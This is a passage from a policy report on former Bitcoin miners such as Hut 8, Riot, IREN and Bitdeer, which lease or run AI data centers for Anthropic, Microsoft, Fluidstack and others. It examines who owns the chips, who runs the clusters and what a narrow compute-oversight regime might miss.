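Whoever buys the computers will probably spend more than Hut 8 does. The state agency puts the first phase's total cost at up to $10 billion, or about $41 million per megawatt of IT capacity. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Denton, which includes the computers, and more than four times what Core Scientific pays per megawatt for buildings.

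Who owns the chips matters most if the partnership ends. If Fluidstack owns them, it could rent the working cluster to someone else. If Anthropic owns them, it could hire another operator or move the chips. While the partnership lasts, Anthropic uses them either way.

Fluidstack's role as operator is clearer. It will be able to see which machines are busy and which have failed, and will control much of the equipment that connects them. How much it can learn about Anthropic's work depends on whether it also manages the software or only provides bare machines. Hut 8, as landlord, will see much less.

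### What Google's promise buys

Google's backstop covers the whole 15-year base term. According to Louisiana Economic Development, it covers both rent and "pass-through obligations", which are costs that a landlord pays and then bills to the tenant. Electricity is usually the largest of these costs.

The backstop makes the building easier to finance. A bank lending for a data center wants to know that someone will still be paying rent in year 12. Fluidstack is a young company, and few banks would rely on its promise alone for $7 billion, but with the backstop they can rely on Google's promise.

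Google's promise to pay gives it some say over who can become an operator, though it doesn't make Google the operator here. A GPU cloud with Google's support can sign leases it could not otherwise afford. Google could also end up paying for space Fluidstack has left. A guarantor in that position would normally want the right to take over the lease, and Google is one of the few companies that could fill 245 megawatts with its own chips.

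### The lease of December 1, 2026

Hut 8's newest lease is with a company it has not named but describes as "a developer of frontier AI models" (Hut 8, 2026). The lease covers about 200 megawatts of grid power that is already connected and switched on. Hut 8 (2026) values it at $7.2 billion over 18 years. *Hut 8 Signs 18-Year, $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hut 8 did not name the site either.

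The rent rises 3% a year. For the payments to total $7.2 billion, they must start at about $308 million a year, or $128 a month for each kilowatt of grid power. The tenant can renew twice, for ten years each time, which would bring the total to about $21.3 billion.

This is a triple-net lease. The $7.2 billion over 18 years works out to $400 million a year, and Hut 8 expects to keep an average of about that much after operating costs, so it expects to spend almost nothing on running the site.

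Hut 8 first has to build the data center. One of its affiliates will do the work and aims to finish in the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after the announcement. Denton took about two years, and even the optimistic plan for the Pecos mine allowed 12 months. Hut 8 may have started design work or ordered equipment before it signed, and the existing connection removes one long wait. But that would still be remarkably fast for a full conversion, and Hut 8 has no earlier in-house AI project to support the date.

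### Moving the Bitcoin machines out

On the same day, Hut 8 changed its agreement with American Bitcoin, its majority-owned mining company, which is backed by two of President Trump's sons. American Bitcoin owns mining machines and has depended on Hut 8 for places to run them. It will give up its rights to space at some of Hut 8's sites, according to CP24's *American Bitcoin shares jump on US$460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal* (2026). It keeps the machines and can move them to other companies' sites, which the old agreement did not allow.

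*Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (secwatch.observer, 2026), an automatically generated summary of Hut 8's filing, lists the payments. Hut 8's subsidiaries pay $25 million up front, $25 million for removals and up to about $410.7 million in monthly payments over 36 months. These add up to the roughly $460 million that American Bitcoin announced. Hut 8's side has also served notice that it wants about 200 megawatts of machines removed, which would be about 55,000 machines if all were Antminer S21 XPs.

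The payment shows how much more the site is worth without the mining machines. At the very low hashprice of December 6, 2026, each S21 XP earned about $5.14 a day, so 55,000 of them would earn about $103 million a year before electricity costs, compared with about $190 million at the late November 2025 hashprice of $35.06. The maximum payment is therefore roughly two and a half to four and a half years of mining revenue, though it may also cover space beyond the first 200 megawatts. Hut 8 can recover it from about a year and a half of the new tenant's rent. Hut 8 also owns most of the company it is paying, so it keeps an indirect interest in part of the money.

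The matching figures suggest that the AI tenant is taking over the space that American Bitcoin is leaving. Hut 8's Vega mine in the Texas Panhandle, which has about 205 megawatts, would fit those figures. If so, this lease is a full conversion, with AI chips replacing mining machines on the same grid connection.

The new 200-megawatt lease would be Hut 8's only large conversion of mining power to AI. The company counts about 1,530 megawatts of grid power under AI leases, including 330 at River Bend and 1,000 at Beacon Point in Texas. Beacon Point must be a new development, because Hut 8's whole operating portfolio in December 2025 was 1,020 megawatts spread over many sites. On these figures, only about 13% of the power Hut 8 has leased for AI comes from mining.

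### What an unnamed tenant hides

Beacon Point also has an unnamed tenant. 中财网's *Hut 8签98亿AI数据中心15年大单 股价早盘涨5%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from July, describes two 15-year leases with one existing customer, covering 704 megawatts of IT capacity and together worth $19.6 billion. Hut 8 redesigned the first hall around Nvidia's equipment and got 57% more capacity from the same land and power. It plans to start handing over the second phase in the second quarter of 2028.

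Hut 8 called this customer "investment-grade", meaning that credit-rating agencies consider it unlikely to default. The label suggests a large, established company, but it is weak evidence of who will use the chips. Hut 8 used the same label for all its AI partners, including those at River Bend, where Google has the strong credit rating and Anthropic is the user.

Beacon Point and the December lease make up nearly four-fifths of the power that Hut 8 has leased for AI. Outsiders can estimate how much computing these sites will hold, but can't add it to any company's total. The December tenant might be a lab that already rents other sites in this report, or a newcomer. Hut 8 calls it a "developer of frontier AI models," but a landlord has an interest in making its tenant sound important. A narrow regime covers the tenant if it is OpenAI or Anthropic, but may not if it is a smaller company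 with large ambitions.

The identity of Hut 8's tenant is hidden only from the public, and probably only temporarily. Hut 8 knows who the tenant is, and its lenders presumably do too, so a government with the power to ask could find out. Satellite images, building permits and deliveries will give outsiders clues as the work goes on. A landlord's later filings may also name a tenant that its press release left out, as Riot's did.

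### Riot and Anthropic

Riot's first lease with a leading lab covers part of its mining campus at Rockdale, Texas. Foley, the law firm that represented Riot, says the lease is for 191 megawatts of IT capacity over 20 years, ending in June 2048, and is worth about $9.1 billion in revenue. Riot is to deliver 96 megawatts in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028. Riot identified the tenant only as a "leading frontier AI lab", but Barchart calls the contract "the Anthropic agreement".

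When Riot announced the Rockdale lease on August 10, 2026, it also disclosed a nonbinding letter of intent for its whole Corsicana campus. *Riot Platforms Soars 20% on Earnings and $28 Billion Corsicana AI Lease* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the signed lease followed on November 4, again with an unnamed lab. In its quarterly filing, however, Riot named Anthropic as the tenant and stated that Anthropic would own and operate the equipment. That fits Riot's description of Rockdale and Corsicana as leases with the same lab.

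The Corsicana lease covers 910 megawatts of IT capacity, about three and a half times as much as Denton, and is by far the largest in this section. According to 蕃新聞's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on Riot's press release, Anthropic leases 332 acres for 15 years for about $28 billion. It can renew twice, for five years each time, which would bring the total to about $54 billion. Anthropic pays rent on all 910 megawatts regardless of how much power it uses.

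Riot will hand over the site in stages:

| Delivery date | IT capacity (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 400 | 400 |
| January 2028 | 200 | 600 |
| July 2028 | 310 | 910 |

Rent for each stage starts no later than 60 days after Riot delivers a site with power. The dates therefore mark when Anthropic gets electricity, and the chips could start running later.

A year earlier, Riot had planned to add buildings and tenants at Corsicana in steps. Riot Platforms (2025) announced in October 2025 that it was starting on the outer structures of two data-center buildings totaling 112 megawatts. Under the new lease, Riot leases the whole campus to one tenant and does less of the building work.

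Construction should cost about $6 million per megawatt, or $5.5 billion in all. Riot puts in $2 million of that per megawatt. Project loans are meant to supply the other $4 million, and the lenders could claim only the project's assets. If Riot can't get the loans, Anthropic pays that part and recovers the money through lower rent. Core Scientific's halls for CoreWeave cost $9.3 million per megawatt, so Riot's budget may not cover everything a finished data center needs.

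Even Riot's smaller share, about $1.8 billion, is nearly twice the roughly $950 million it had in cash and bitcoin at the end of September. It had already sold 20,264 bitcoins in nine months, for about $1.5 billion, mostly to pay for data centers. The stages spread the spending into 2028, but Riot will need more money or loans against the lease.

Riot has mined bitcoin at Corsicana since 2024, but the lease covers the entire campus, so Riot will have to move or retire its machines there. It has little reason to regret this, because each bitcoin it mined in the third quarter of 2026 cost about $78,800, including wear on the machines, or roughly 11% more than the coin was worth.

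Moadel mentions a possible moratorium on data centers in Texas as a risk to Riot's construction schedule, which runs through 2028. Riot's existing grid connection may not protect it from a ban on new data-center buildings.

For now, Riot's AI business is small. According to Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms Signs 241MW Of AI Data Center Leases*, Riot delivered 25 megawatts to AMD in the second quarter and is building 25 more. Riot's signed leases total 1,151 megawatts, so about 2% of that capacity was earning rent at the end of September. Base rent for the third quarter was $7.7 million, compared with $116 million in mining revenue.

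### Other miners with similar leases

Fluidstack and Google had used the same arrangement with other miners before River Bend. The table lists the main leases that TeraWulf and Cipher announced in 2025. Google guaranteed only part of what Fluidstack owed under those leases.

| Landlord and site | Tenant | Guarantor | Megawatts | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | Google, in part | Over 360 | August 2025 |
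| TeraWulf and partner, Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack | Google, in part | 168 | October 2025 |
| Cipher, Barber Lake, Texas | Fluidstack | Google, in part | 168 | September 2025 |
| Cipher, Black Pearl, Texas | Amazon Web Services | No outside guarantor | 300 | November 2025 |

CleanSpark, another large miner, has since signed an AI lease of its own.

Cipher reported its first rent, from Black Pearl, for the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). More halls at Black Pearl and Barber Lake were due to open by the end of the year. Cipher also extended the Barber Lake lease to 20 years, which raised the lease's value to $9.1 billion.

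With River Bend, the leases in the table give Fluidstack more than 900 megawatts at former miners' sites, over one and a half times what CoreWeave rents from Core Scientific. Fluidstack, which few people outside the industry have heard of, could soon be running several very large clusters. Its customer at River Bend is a leading lab. If the same is true elsewhere, a narrow regime covers the models but not the company that runs the machines. Rules on physical security or reporting suspicious use might then not apply to those best placed to follow them.

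### Who controls the computing

The table lists answers to the four questions for Hut 8's leases and for Riot's with Anthropic as of early December 2026, when none of these sites had opened.

| Site | Power and buildings | AI chips | Running the cluster | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Bend, 245 MW | Hut 8 | Undisclosed | Fluidstack | Anthropic's |
| Beacon Point, 704 MW | Hut 8 | Undisclosed, probably Nvidia chips | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
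| Hut 8's December lease, about 200 MW from the grid | Hut 8 | Probably the tenant | Probably the tenant | Undisclosed |
| Rockdale, 191 MW | Riot | Probably Anthropic | Probably Anthropic | Anthropic's, by press accounts |
| Corsicana, 910 MW | Riot, though Anthropic may pay for much of the building | Anthropic | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic's |

Riot's smaller leases with AMD resemble AMD's leases from Core Scientific. AMD is the tenant, and the users could be AMD's own engineers or its customers.

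At Rockdale, Corsicana and River Bend together, former miners are providing 1,346 megawatts of IT capacity for Anthropic, more than five times as much as Denton has. Few companies are easier for a narrow regime to name than Anthropic, but the leases change its role. When a lab rents from Amazon or Google, the hyperscaler runs the machines, and a government could ask the hyperscaler what it sees. At Corsicana, Anthropic will run its own machines. A rule requiring cloud companies to report their largest customers would therefore not cover that site, because no cloud company operates there. A rule that bound Anthropic directly would still work as well as before.

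None of the contracts specifies whether Anthropic will train new models at these sites or serve existing ones. Bradbury said that Hut 8's capacity would help Anthropic "continue advancing the capabilities of our models", which suggests training but doesn't commit Anthropic to it.

### What power the landlord keeps

As a miner, Riot decides when every machine at Corsicana runs. When the Texas grid is short of power, Riot can switch them off and be paid for it. It earned $24.7 million in credits for cutting its power use in the third quarter of 2026. Once Anthropic's equipment is in place, Riot will own the site, but someone else will decide what runs there and when.

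How much Riot can still observe at a site depends on how much work it does there. The Rockdale contract is titled "Data Center Lease and Services Agreement", according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Platforms Details Q2 2026 Results* (2026), so Riot will have duties beyond collecting rent. Barchart reports that Riot expects to keep 80% to 90% of revenue after operating costs at Rockdale and about 99% at Corsicana. That implies spending roughly $250,000 to $480,000 per megawatt each year at Rockdale, but only about $20,000 at Corsicana. Riot will probably have many technicians at Rockdale and very few people at Corsicana.

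Commercial landlords usually keep a right to enter for inspections and repairs, often with notice and an escort in secure areas. Such a right would let Riot or Hut 8 check roughly how many racks are in a hall, but not what the chips are computing. A lab worried about theft of its models also has good reason to keep visitors away from the machines.

The landlord's strongest physical power is over the electricity. Whoever controls the substation can shut down all the computers it supplies at once, without understanding what they are doing. Hut 8 arranged River Bend's power supply from Entergy, and the pass-through charges suggest that it will pay the utility and bill Fluidstack. If so, Hut 8, like Core Scientific, would see the site's power use, and it might also be able to cut the supply.

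But a landlord can't freely cut off a tenant that pays. Cutting off Corsicana without a legal reason would risk about $5 million a day in rent, before any damages, and the project's loans would depend on that rent. A landlord might disconnect a tenant in a fire or under a government order, but it is poorly suited to decide on its own that a training run has become dangerous.

A default would give the landlord more freedom, since it can usually end the lease of a tenant that stops paying. At River Bend, Google's backstop makes this less likely, because Hut 8 can keep collecting rent even if Fluidstack fails. At Rockdale, an investment-grade backstop was still under negotiation in August 2026, according to Pulse 2.0, and Morgan Stanley was lending Riot $573 million in the meantime. Most leases also require the tenant to obey the law, so a serious violation could count as a default even if the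 tenant paid its rent on time.

A landlord that took back a building would not get a working cluster, because the chips would still belong to the tenant, its lenders or whoever else had bought them. The landlord would have an empty hall with a very large power supply, and would need a new tenant quickly to repay its own loans. These leases run for 15 to 20 years, longer than most of today's leading labs have existed, so a site that Anthropic uses in 2028 could have a very different occupant before the lease ends.

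## IREN and Bitdeer own the chips and rent them out

IREN, an Australian company that began as the Bitcoin miner Iris Energy, fills its own buildings with AI chips and charges customers to use the chips. Bitdeer, a miner based in Singapore, offers the same kind of service on a much smaller scale. Hut 8 and Riot instead rent out powered sites.

Both companies run GPU clouds, so they choose who uses the chips. A narrow set of rules is more likely to miss operators like these than to miss landlords.

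### Two ways to fill a mine with chips

IREN mined bitcoin at three sites in British Columbia and one in Childress, Texas. In early 2024 it rented 248 Nvidia H100s to its first AI customer, Poolside, a startup that trains models to write software. By November 2025 it counted 23,000 AI chips in its fleet.

In British Columbia, IREN has mostly reused its mining halls. At Prince George, it replaces the mining machines with air-cooled AI servers in the same building, and it planned to do the same at its other two Canadian sites, Mackenzie and Canal Flats. Air-cooled servers are easier to fit into a mine than the liquid-cooled racks at Denton. Kent Draper, IREN's chief commercial officer, says air-cooled servers suit customers who want 500 to 4,000 chips.

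This method has limits, and IREN has since begun levelling ground at Mackenzie for a new liquid-cooled data center. At Childress, it is constructing liquid-cooled buildings, called Horizon, beside the mine. They can hold racks of up to 200 kilowatts, and their network can connect 100 megawatts of chips into a single cluster for training.

### The Microsoft contract

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to rent chips at Childress for five years for about $9.7 billion. The contract covers 200 megawatts of IT capacity in four buildings, Horizon 1 to 4. IREN told investors that each building would hold 19,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or 76,000 in all. Together, the chips would have the peak speed of about 190,000 H100s, which is three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate for Denton.

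Microsoft will pay about $1.94 billion a year once all four buildings are running. That is $9.7 million per megawatt, or $2.91 per chip per hour if every chip is always available. It is also about $1,107 per megawatt-hour, compared with the $140 to $200 that most former miners receive as landlords.

To judge whether the deal was worthwhile, IREN charged the project an internal rent of $130 per kilowatt per month, which it considers a market rate. A landlord charging that rent for 200 megawatts would earn $312 million a year, or 16% of what Microsoft pays IREN.

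Most of the other 84% goes toward the hardware. Dell is supplying the chips and related equipment for $5.8 billion, or $29 million per megawatt, about three times what Core Scientific's CoreWeave halls cost to build. IREN expected to keep 85% of the revenue after direct running costs, which leaves about $1.65 billion a year, or $1.34 billion after the internal rent. That comes to $6.7 billion over five years, not much more than the price of the hardware.

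IREN still forecast a return in the low double digits before borrowing, and 25% to 30% with $2.5 billion of debt. IREN assumed in both cases that the chips would be worthless when the contract ends. If they kept a fifth of their value, the return before borrowing would rise to the high teens. IREN's profit depends heavily on how fast AI chips lose value, a risk that Hut 8 and Riot leave to their tenants.

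So far, old chips have held their value well. IREN said in November 2026 that customers had signed new multi-year contracts at twice the earlier price for its H100s, which Nvidia launched in 2022. But customers signed those contracts during a severe shortage, and the Microsoft contract runs into 2031.

### Horizon 1 opens, then needs new cables

IREN delivered Horizon 1 to Microsoft in August 2026, according to The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026). The building has 50 megawatts of IT capacity, and its cluster passed Nvidia performance tests.

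One account of IREN's results, 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), instead puts completion in November 2026. But it also gives a start date of June 2025 and a total time of 14 months, which would mean completion in August 2026.

IREN compares its 14 months with an industry benchmark from JLL, a property company, of 18 months for a 50-megawatt data center without chips. IREN built Horizon 1 on a campus that already had power, so a developer starting from nothing should not expect to match that time.

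After the handover, Microsoft asked IREN to upgrade part of the network so that the 200 megawatts could support the latest frontier models. According to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's November 5 earnings call, IREN now expects to finish in January 2027, or possibly as late as the end of February, depending on its suppliers. Co-chief executive Daniel Roberts said the work consisted of new cables, labour and a different installation method, that it would cost very little, and that IREN would owe no penalties for the delay.

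At the time of the call, Horizon 2 had its chips, and Dell was testing them. Horizon 3 had power in three halls and all its chips on site. Chips for Horizon 4 were due within weeks. By early November, IREN had bought nearly all the equipment but had delivered only a quarter of Microsoft's capacity.

The delay pushed IREN's target of more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue (the yearly rate at which its contracts bring in money) from the end of 2026 to January 31, 2027. EconoTimes' *IREN Targets More Than $4 Billion in ARR by Jan. 31, 2027* (2026) still gave the January date on December 4.

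Roberts presented the change as a favour to a good customer, which is plausible. Microsoft seems to be paying for Horizon 1 during the work, since IREN expected to earn about a quarter of its $1 billion in annualised revenue in the December quarter, as it would without an interruption. But investors had reason to worry, because Reuters reported on the day of the call that Microsoft was examining projects by IREN and other GPU clouds more strictly. IREN's shares fell 17% that day.

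### The quarter when AI overtook mining

In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, IREN earned $578.2 million from Bitcoin mining and $128.8 million from AI, according to Pulse 2.0's *IREN*. In the next quarter, July to September, it earned more from AI than from mining.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud revenue | $71 million | $200 million |
| Mining revenue | $67 million | $28 million |
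| Net loss | $684 million | $263 million |
| Running IT capacity for AI, end of quarter | 41 MW | 93 MW |
| Running annual revenue, end of quarter | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion |

Horizon 1 accounts for nearly all of the growth in capacity and, through its share of the Microsoft contract (about $485 million a year), nearly all of the growth in annualized revenue. IREN planned to retire most of its mining machines by the end of December.

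IREN's total revenue was $228 million, slightly less than the $240 million it took in a year earlier, when it was mainly a miner. AI revenue had roughly made up for the lost mining revenue but had not yet increased the total.

IREN reported that its AI business kept 86% of revenue after direct costs. That figure leaves out depreciation, the accounting charge for equipment losing value, which is the largest cost for a company that owns chips. If IREN spreads the $5.8 billion of Microsoft hardware evenly over five years, depreciation will equal about 60% of what Microsoft pays.

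### Who else rents from IREN

IREN's signed contracts were worth $20.3 billion in future revenue on September 30. Microsoft accounted for $9.6 billion, or 47%, and Nvidia for $3.4 billion, or 17%. AI developers, frontier labs and "channel partners", which resell computing, made up the remaining $7.2 billion.

Customers with investment-grade credit ratings account for $13 billion, about two-thirds of the total. Microsoft and Nvidia together account for the same amount, so they appear to be the only customers in that group.

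Nvidia's contract with IREN lasts five years and covers Nvidia's internal work, according to MarketBeat's *IREN Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Nvidia trains its own AI models. It has also agreed to invest $2.1 billion in IREN in stages as IREN installs chips, with the last stage due when IREN reaches 600,000 chips. Nvidia is therefore IREN's supplier, customer and investor, much as AMD is to Core Scientific.

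Nvidia is neither a hyperscaler nor a leading lab in the usual sense, so a narrow regime would miss whatever it trains at IREN's sites. Nvidia is so well known that a government could easily close this gap by adding it to the list.

The $7.2 billion group is harder to assess. It includes at least one unnamed frontier lab, which expanded its contract after September. In November 2025, IREN named three other customers: Together AI and Fireworks AI, which run open models for software developers, and Fluidstack, the GPU cloud at River Bend. Together AI and Fluidstack also rent computing to others, so IREN may not know who the final users are.

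IREN's reported prices allow a rough estimate of this group's size. Three-year contracts signed during the quarter pay $19 million to $23 million a year per megawatt of IT capacity. Five-year contracts signed during the quarter pay about $17 million, and those signed after it ended pay $22 million. At those prices, the whole $7.2 billion would correspond to 65 to 125 megawatts, or about 25,000 to 48,000 chips at Horizon's density. Older contracts probably pay less, so the true capacity could be larger.

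Even the upper figure is less than half of Denton's capacity, and several customers and the unnamed lab share it. So between 17% and 53% of IREN's signed business by value is for customers that a narrow regime would not cover, depending on who is in the mixed group.

These customers also need a lot of cash. IREN said its newest five-year contracts include prepayments covering about 90% of the cost of the chips, and customers with weaker credit usually pay more up front. At the price IREN paid for the Horizon hardware, a customer that wanted 10 megawatts, or about 3,800 chips, would pay roughly $260 million in advance. A well-funded startup could afford that, but a small, obscure group probably couldn't.

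IREN's unsold capacity matters more for the future. The company had about 800 megawatts under construction in November, nearly nine times what it was running for AI. When an analyst asked how much of the roughly 500 megawatts due in 2027 already had customers, Roberts said that Nvidia and frontier labs had taken some of it, but he gave no figure.

IREN also holds grid connections for more than 5,000 megawatts, including 2,000 at Sweetwater in West Texas. The 35,000 megawatts in its development pipeline are much less certain, because IREN has not signed connection agreements for them.

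### Paying for the chips

IREN used several sources of financing for the Microsoft contract. Microsoft pays 20% of the contract's value in advance, one building at a time. These prepayments total about $1.9 billion and cover a third of the hardware cost. TechInformed reports that IREN credits the money back to Microsoft after the 24th month of service, so it works like an interest-free loan. Dell also gives IREN until 30 days after shipment to pay.

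IREN planned to borrow another $2.5 billion against the chips and Microsoft's future payments. It expected the remaining $1.4 billion to come from its cash, its income and the sale of shares or bonds.

The parent company, IREN, guaranteed the payments to Dell unconditionally, so Dell can seek payment from IREN as a whole if the project fails. Riot's planned loans for Corsicana would not expose Riot as a whole in this way.

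IREN has also leased some chips for Prince George. In these leases, a finance company buys the chips and IREN pays for them over two or three years. IREN decides who uses them, but the finance company may be the legal owner until the last payment. A rule for "owners" of AI chips could therefore cover the finance company rather than IREN.

IREN owed $10.2 billion at the end of September, mainly in convertible bonds, which pay little interest because holders can exchange them for shares. Most of the bonds are due in 2032 or later. IREN had $5.8 billion in cash but had set aside about $2.3 billion of it, mostly for chip purchases.

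The company's capital spending came to about $5 billion in the September quarter, 22 times its revenue. Core Scientific, which doesn't buy chips, spent about four times its revenue in the same period.

A June 2026 estimate put the funding gap for IREN's plans at $21.1 billion, about two-fifths of the roughly $50 billion gap for all former miners. IREN's share is so large mainly because it buys its own chips. A landlord with the same number of megawatts would need perhaps a quarter as much money, and its tenant might provide some of that.

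By November, IREN put its funding gap at $6 billion. It planned to spend another $15 billion by June 2027 and had funding for about $9 billion. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, since it covers only the current fiscal year and IREN had cut its spending plans in the meantime. But the company had also raised a lot of money, including $6.5 billion in chip financing since May.

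IREN listed $12 billion to $15 billion in further funding that it could raise without issuing shares or more convertible bonds. Most of it would be loans against buildings, chips and customer contracts. The Microsoft contract is especially useful for borrowing because Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating, and IREN wants to use the contract to borrow against all four Horizon buildings.

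Roberts blamed the spending cuts on the state of financial markets and said that demand had never been stronger. Prices support his claim about demand. At $22 million a year per megawatt, revenue from a new contract would cover the price of Horizon-type hardware in about 16 months, before other costs. At the median revenue for GPU clouds in the second quarter, covering that price would take about three and a half years.

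Lenders and large customers therefore strongly influence what IREN builds. A contract with Microsoft attracts cheap loans, while a little-known customer has to provide most of the money itself. This arrangement favours companies that a narrow regime already covers, although that could change if investors became willing to lend against the chips alone.

### Bitdeer's small AI cloud

Bitdeer split in 2021 from Bitmain, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's Bitcoin mining machines. Jihan Wu, who co-founded Bitmain in Beijing, took over Bitdeer in the split. Bitdeer is based in Singapore and trades on Nasdaq. It mines in the United States, Norway and Bhutan, among other places, and it designs mining machines that compete with Bitmain's.

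Bitdeer's AI business was tiny in late 2025. In October, according to TipRanks, it had 584 AI chips, and customers were renting 510 of them. Customers were still testing the rest, which were new Nvidia B200s. The business brought in about $8 million a year, or roughly $1.79 an hour for each rented chip. IREN's Horizon 1 alone holds more than 30 times as many chips.

Bitdeer's mining used far more power than its AI chips. Its own mining machines were making 41.2 million trillion guesses per second that month. If they used an average of 20 joules per trillion guesses, they drew about 820 megawatts. The 584 AI chips would have needed about one megawatt.

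At the time, Bitdeer was adding eight Nvidia NVL72 systems in Malaysia, which would about double its fleet. It sells computing by the hour or under longer contracts, and most of its customers are not publicly known. Because Bitdeer has so few chips, they are probably small AI developers and ordinary businesses.

Bitdeer's plans for its own power are much larger. In late 2025 it intended to develop a 570-megawatt site in Clarington, Ohio, for AI and to convert two mines, one of about 175 megawatts at Tydal, Norway, and a much smaller one in Washington State.

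Bitdeer probably can't fill its larger sites with its own chips. At IREN's price, hardware for 100 megawatts would cost $2.9 billion, and Bitdeer has no customer like Microsoft to help pay for it. Leasing the sites to a large tenant would be much easier to finance. If Bitdeer takes that route, it will run a small GPU cloud in Asia and lease out much larger sites in Norway and Ohio.

A US rule that applies to data centers on American soil would not cover Bitdeer's chips in Singapore or Malaysia. But the chips are American products, and the US government can set conditions on their export.

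### Chinese ties and the MineOne order

The US government has already forced one foreign-owned mining company off land the company owned. In 2022, MineOne, which was majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought property in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and built a Bitcoin mine there. The site was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which controls part of the country's nuclear missile force.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases for security risks, including purchases of land near sensitive military sites. MineOne had not told the committee about the purchase, and the committee learned of it from a tip. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Microsoft, which has a data center nearby, had warned the committee about the mine.

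On May 13, 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne to remove its equipment within 90 days and sell the land within 120. The government objected to the mine's location beside the base and to its foreign-made equipment, which it said could help with spying. CleanSpark, an American miner, had agreed to buy the site a few days earlier.

The order shows that the government can act strongly against a site's owner, even after the mine is running. But it depended on two unusual facts, that the mine stood next to nuclear missiles and that someone reported it. The government would have a weaker case against the same company on a remote plot in Texas. The order also had nothing to do with how much computing the site could do or for whom.

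A second concern is that someone could use Bitmain's mining machines remotely to spy or to disrupt the US power grid. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the Department of Homeland Security had been investigating this possibility. Bitmain denied that it could control machines from China. Replacing the mining machines with Nvidia chips would remove much of this risk, but it would also give the site's owner control over far more valuable equipment.

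Bitdeer has not faced a public order like MineOne's. Its link to Bitmain is mainly through its founder and its history, and the two companies now compete. Still, a U.S. agency reviewing a large AI project in Ohio would probably look closely at who controls Bitdeer and who could enter the building or log in to its systems.

Similar questions apply to other miners. BitFuFu, also based in Singapore, has close business ties to Bitmain. Cango was a Chinese car-finance company until it bought a large fleet of Bitmain machines in late 2024, and it has since announced AI plans. According to the public record, neither was a significant AI operator by autumn 2026.

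Foreign ownership alone is a poor measure of the risk. IREN is foreign too, but it is from Australia, a close US ally whose investors can qualify for exemptions from parts of the committee's review. The committee reviews purchases of land and companies, so it normally wouldn't review a foreign customer that only rents chips from IREN or Bitdeer. Bills in Congress on remote access to AI chips are meant to cover such rentals.

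### Who owns and runs what

IREN's business with Microsoft differs enough from its other business to need separate answers.

| | IREN for Microsoft, 200 MW | IREN for other customers | Bitdeer's AI cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | 50 MW handed over by autumn 2026 | About 43 MW running on September 30, 2026 | 584 chips in October 2025 |
| Power and buildings | IREN | IREN | Probably other companies, at least in part |
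| AI chips | IREN | IREN, some through leases | Bitdeer |
| Running the cluster | IREN looks after the hardware, and Microsoft probably controls the work | IREN, or the customer on bare machines | Bitdeer, perhaps with its customers |
| Models | Undisclosed | Nvidia's, an unnamed lab's and smaller developers' | Undisclosed |

IREN's accounts suggest that Microsoft may control the cluster it rents. IREN classed $135 million of its $200 million in AI revenue for the September quarter as services and $65 million as leasing. The leasing revenue probably comes from Microsoft, because Horizon 1 would have earned about $60 million between mid-August and the end of September.

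Accounting rules treat a contract as a lease when the customer decides how to use a specific piece of equipment. If the match is right, Microsoft directs the machines at Horizon 1 almost as if it owned them. Its power to have the network rebuilt after delivery is consistent with that.

Microsoft could use the chips for its own models, for those of a lab such as OpenAI or for its cloud customers. IREN says the new network will support the latest frontier models, which could mean that Microsoft will train models there or only serve them. In either case, a narrow regime would cover Microsoft as a hyperscaler if the rules apply to computing it rents as well as what it owns.

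IREN can see more than a landlord can because its staff replace failed chips and maintain the network. They can probably tell how many machines are working together and how hard. IREN also uses Nvidia software that slows the chips when total power demand gets too high, which lets it install more chips than the power supply could run at full speed. IREN could use this software to limit a cluster's speed without cutting the power, although a customer with a strict contract would object.

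As with Fluidstack at River Bend, how much IREN knows about its customers' work depends on whether it also manages the software. IREN has acquired Mirantis, which makes software for managing clusters. If more customers use that software, IREN will do more of the work of running their clusters and could learn more about what the clusters are used for.

### Could either company train a large model itself?

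IREN has most of the physical infrastructure it would need to train a frontier model. Two Horizon buildings joined into one cluster would hold 38,000 GB300s, and IREN's engineers have already shown that they can get such machines working together in one building. The company would still need training data, suitable software and researchers who know how to build a frontier model, and it has announced no plan to develop one.

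IREN also can't freely use the chips, because Microsoft has rented all four Horizon buildings and lenders are counting on its payments. Taking chips away from Microsoft would break the contract that pays for them. IREN's realistic option would be to hold back some of its new capacity in 2027. At the price of its latest five-year contracts, using 38,000 chips for 90 days would mean giving up about $540 million in revenue. IREN is unlikely to do that while it still needs to find $6 billion.

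IREN could much more easily rent such a cluster to someone else. Any developer with enough money could bring its own researchers and start training without owning a building, a grid connection or chips. For 100 megawatts, the 90% prepayment would be about $2.6 billion, which limits the likely customers to large companies, governments and the richest AI startups. Some of these are neither hyperscalers nor leading labs, so IREN would know about a deal with them well before a regulator that watched only those two groups.

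In late 2025, Bitdeer had far too few chips for a large training run, with less than one-thirtieth of the number in Horizon 1. Bitdeer could help a customer adapt an existing model or train a small one. To host frontier training, it would need a tenant to bring tens of thousands of chips to Ohio or Norway, and that tenant would then run the cluster.

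## CoreWeave and Crusoe began in crypto mining and now run frontier-scale clusters

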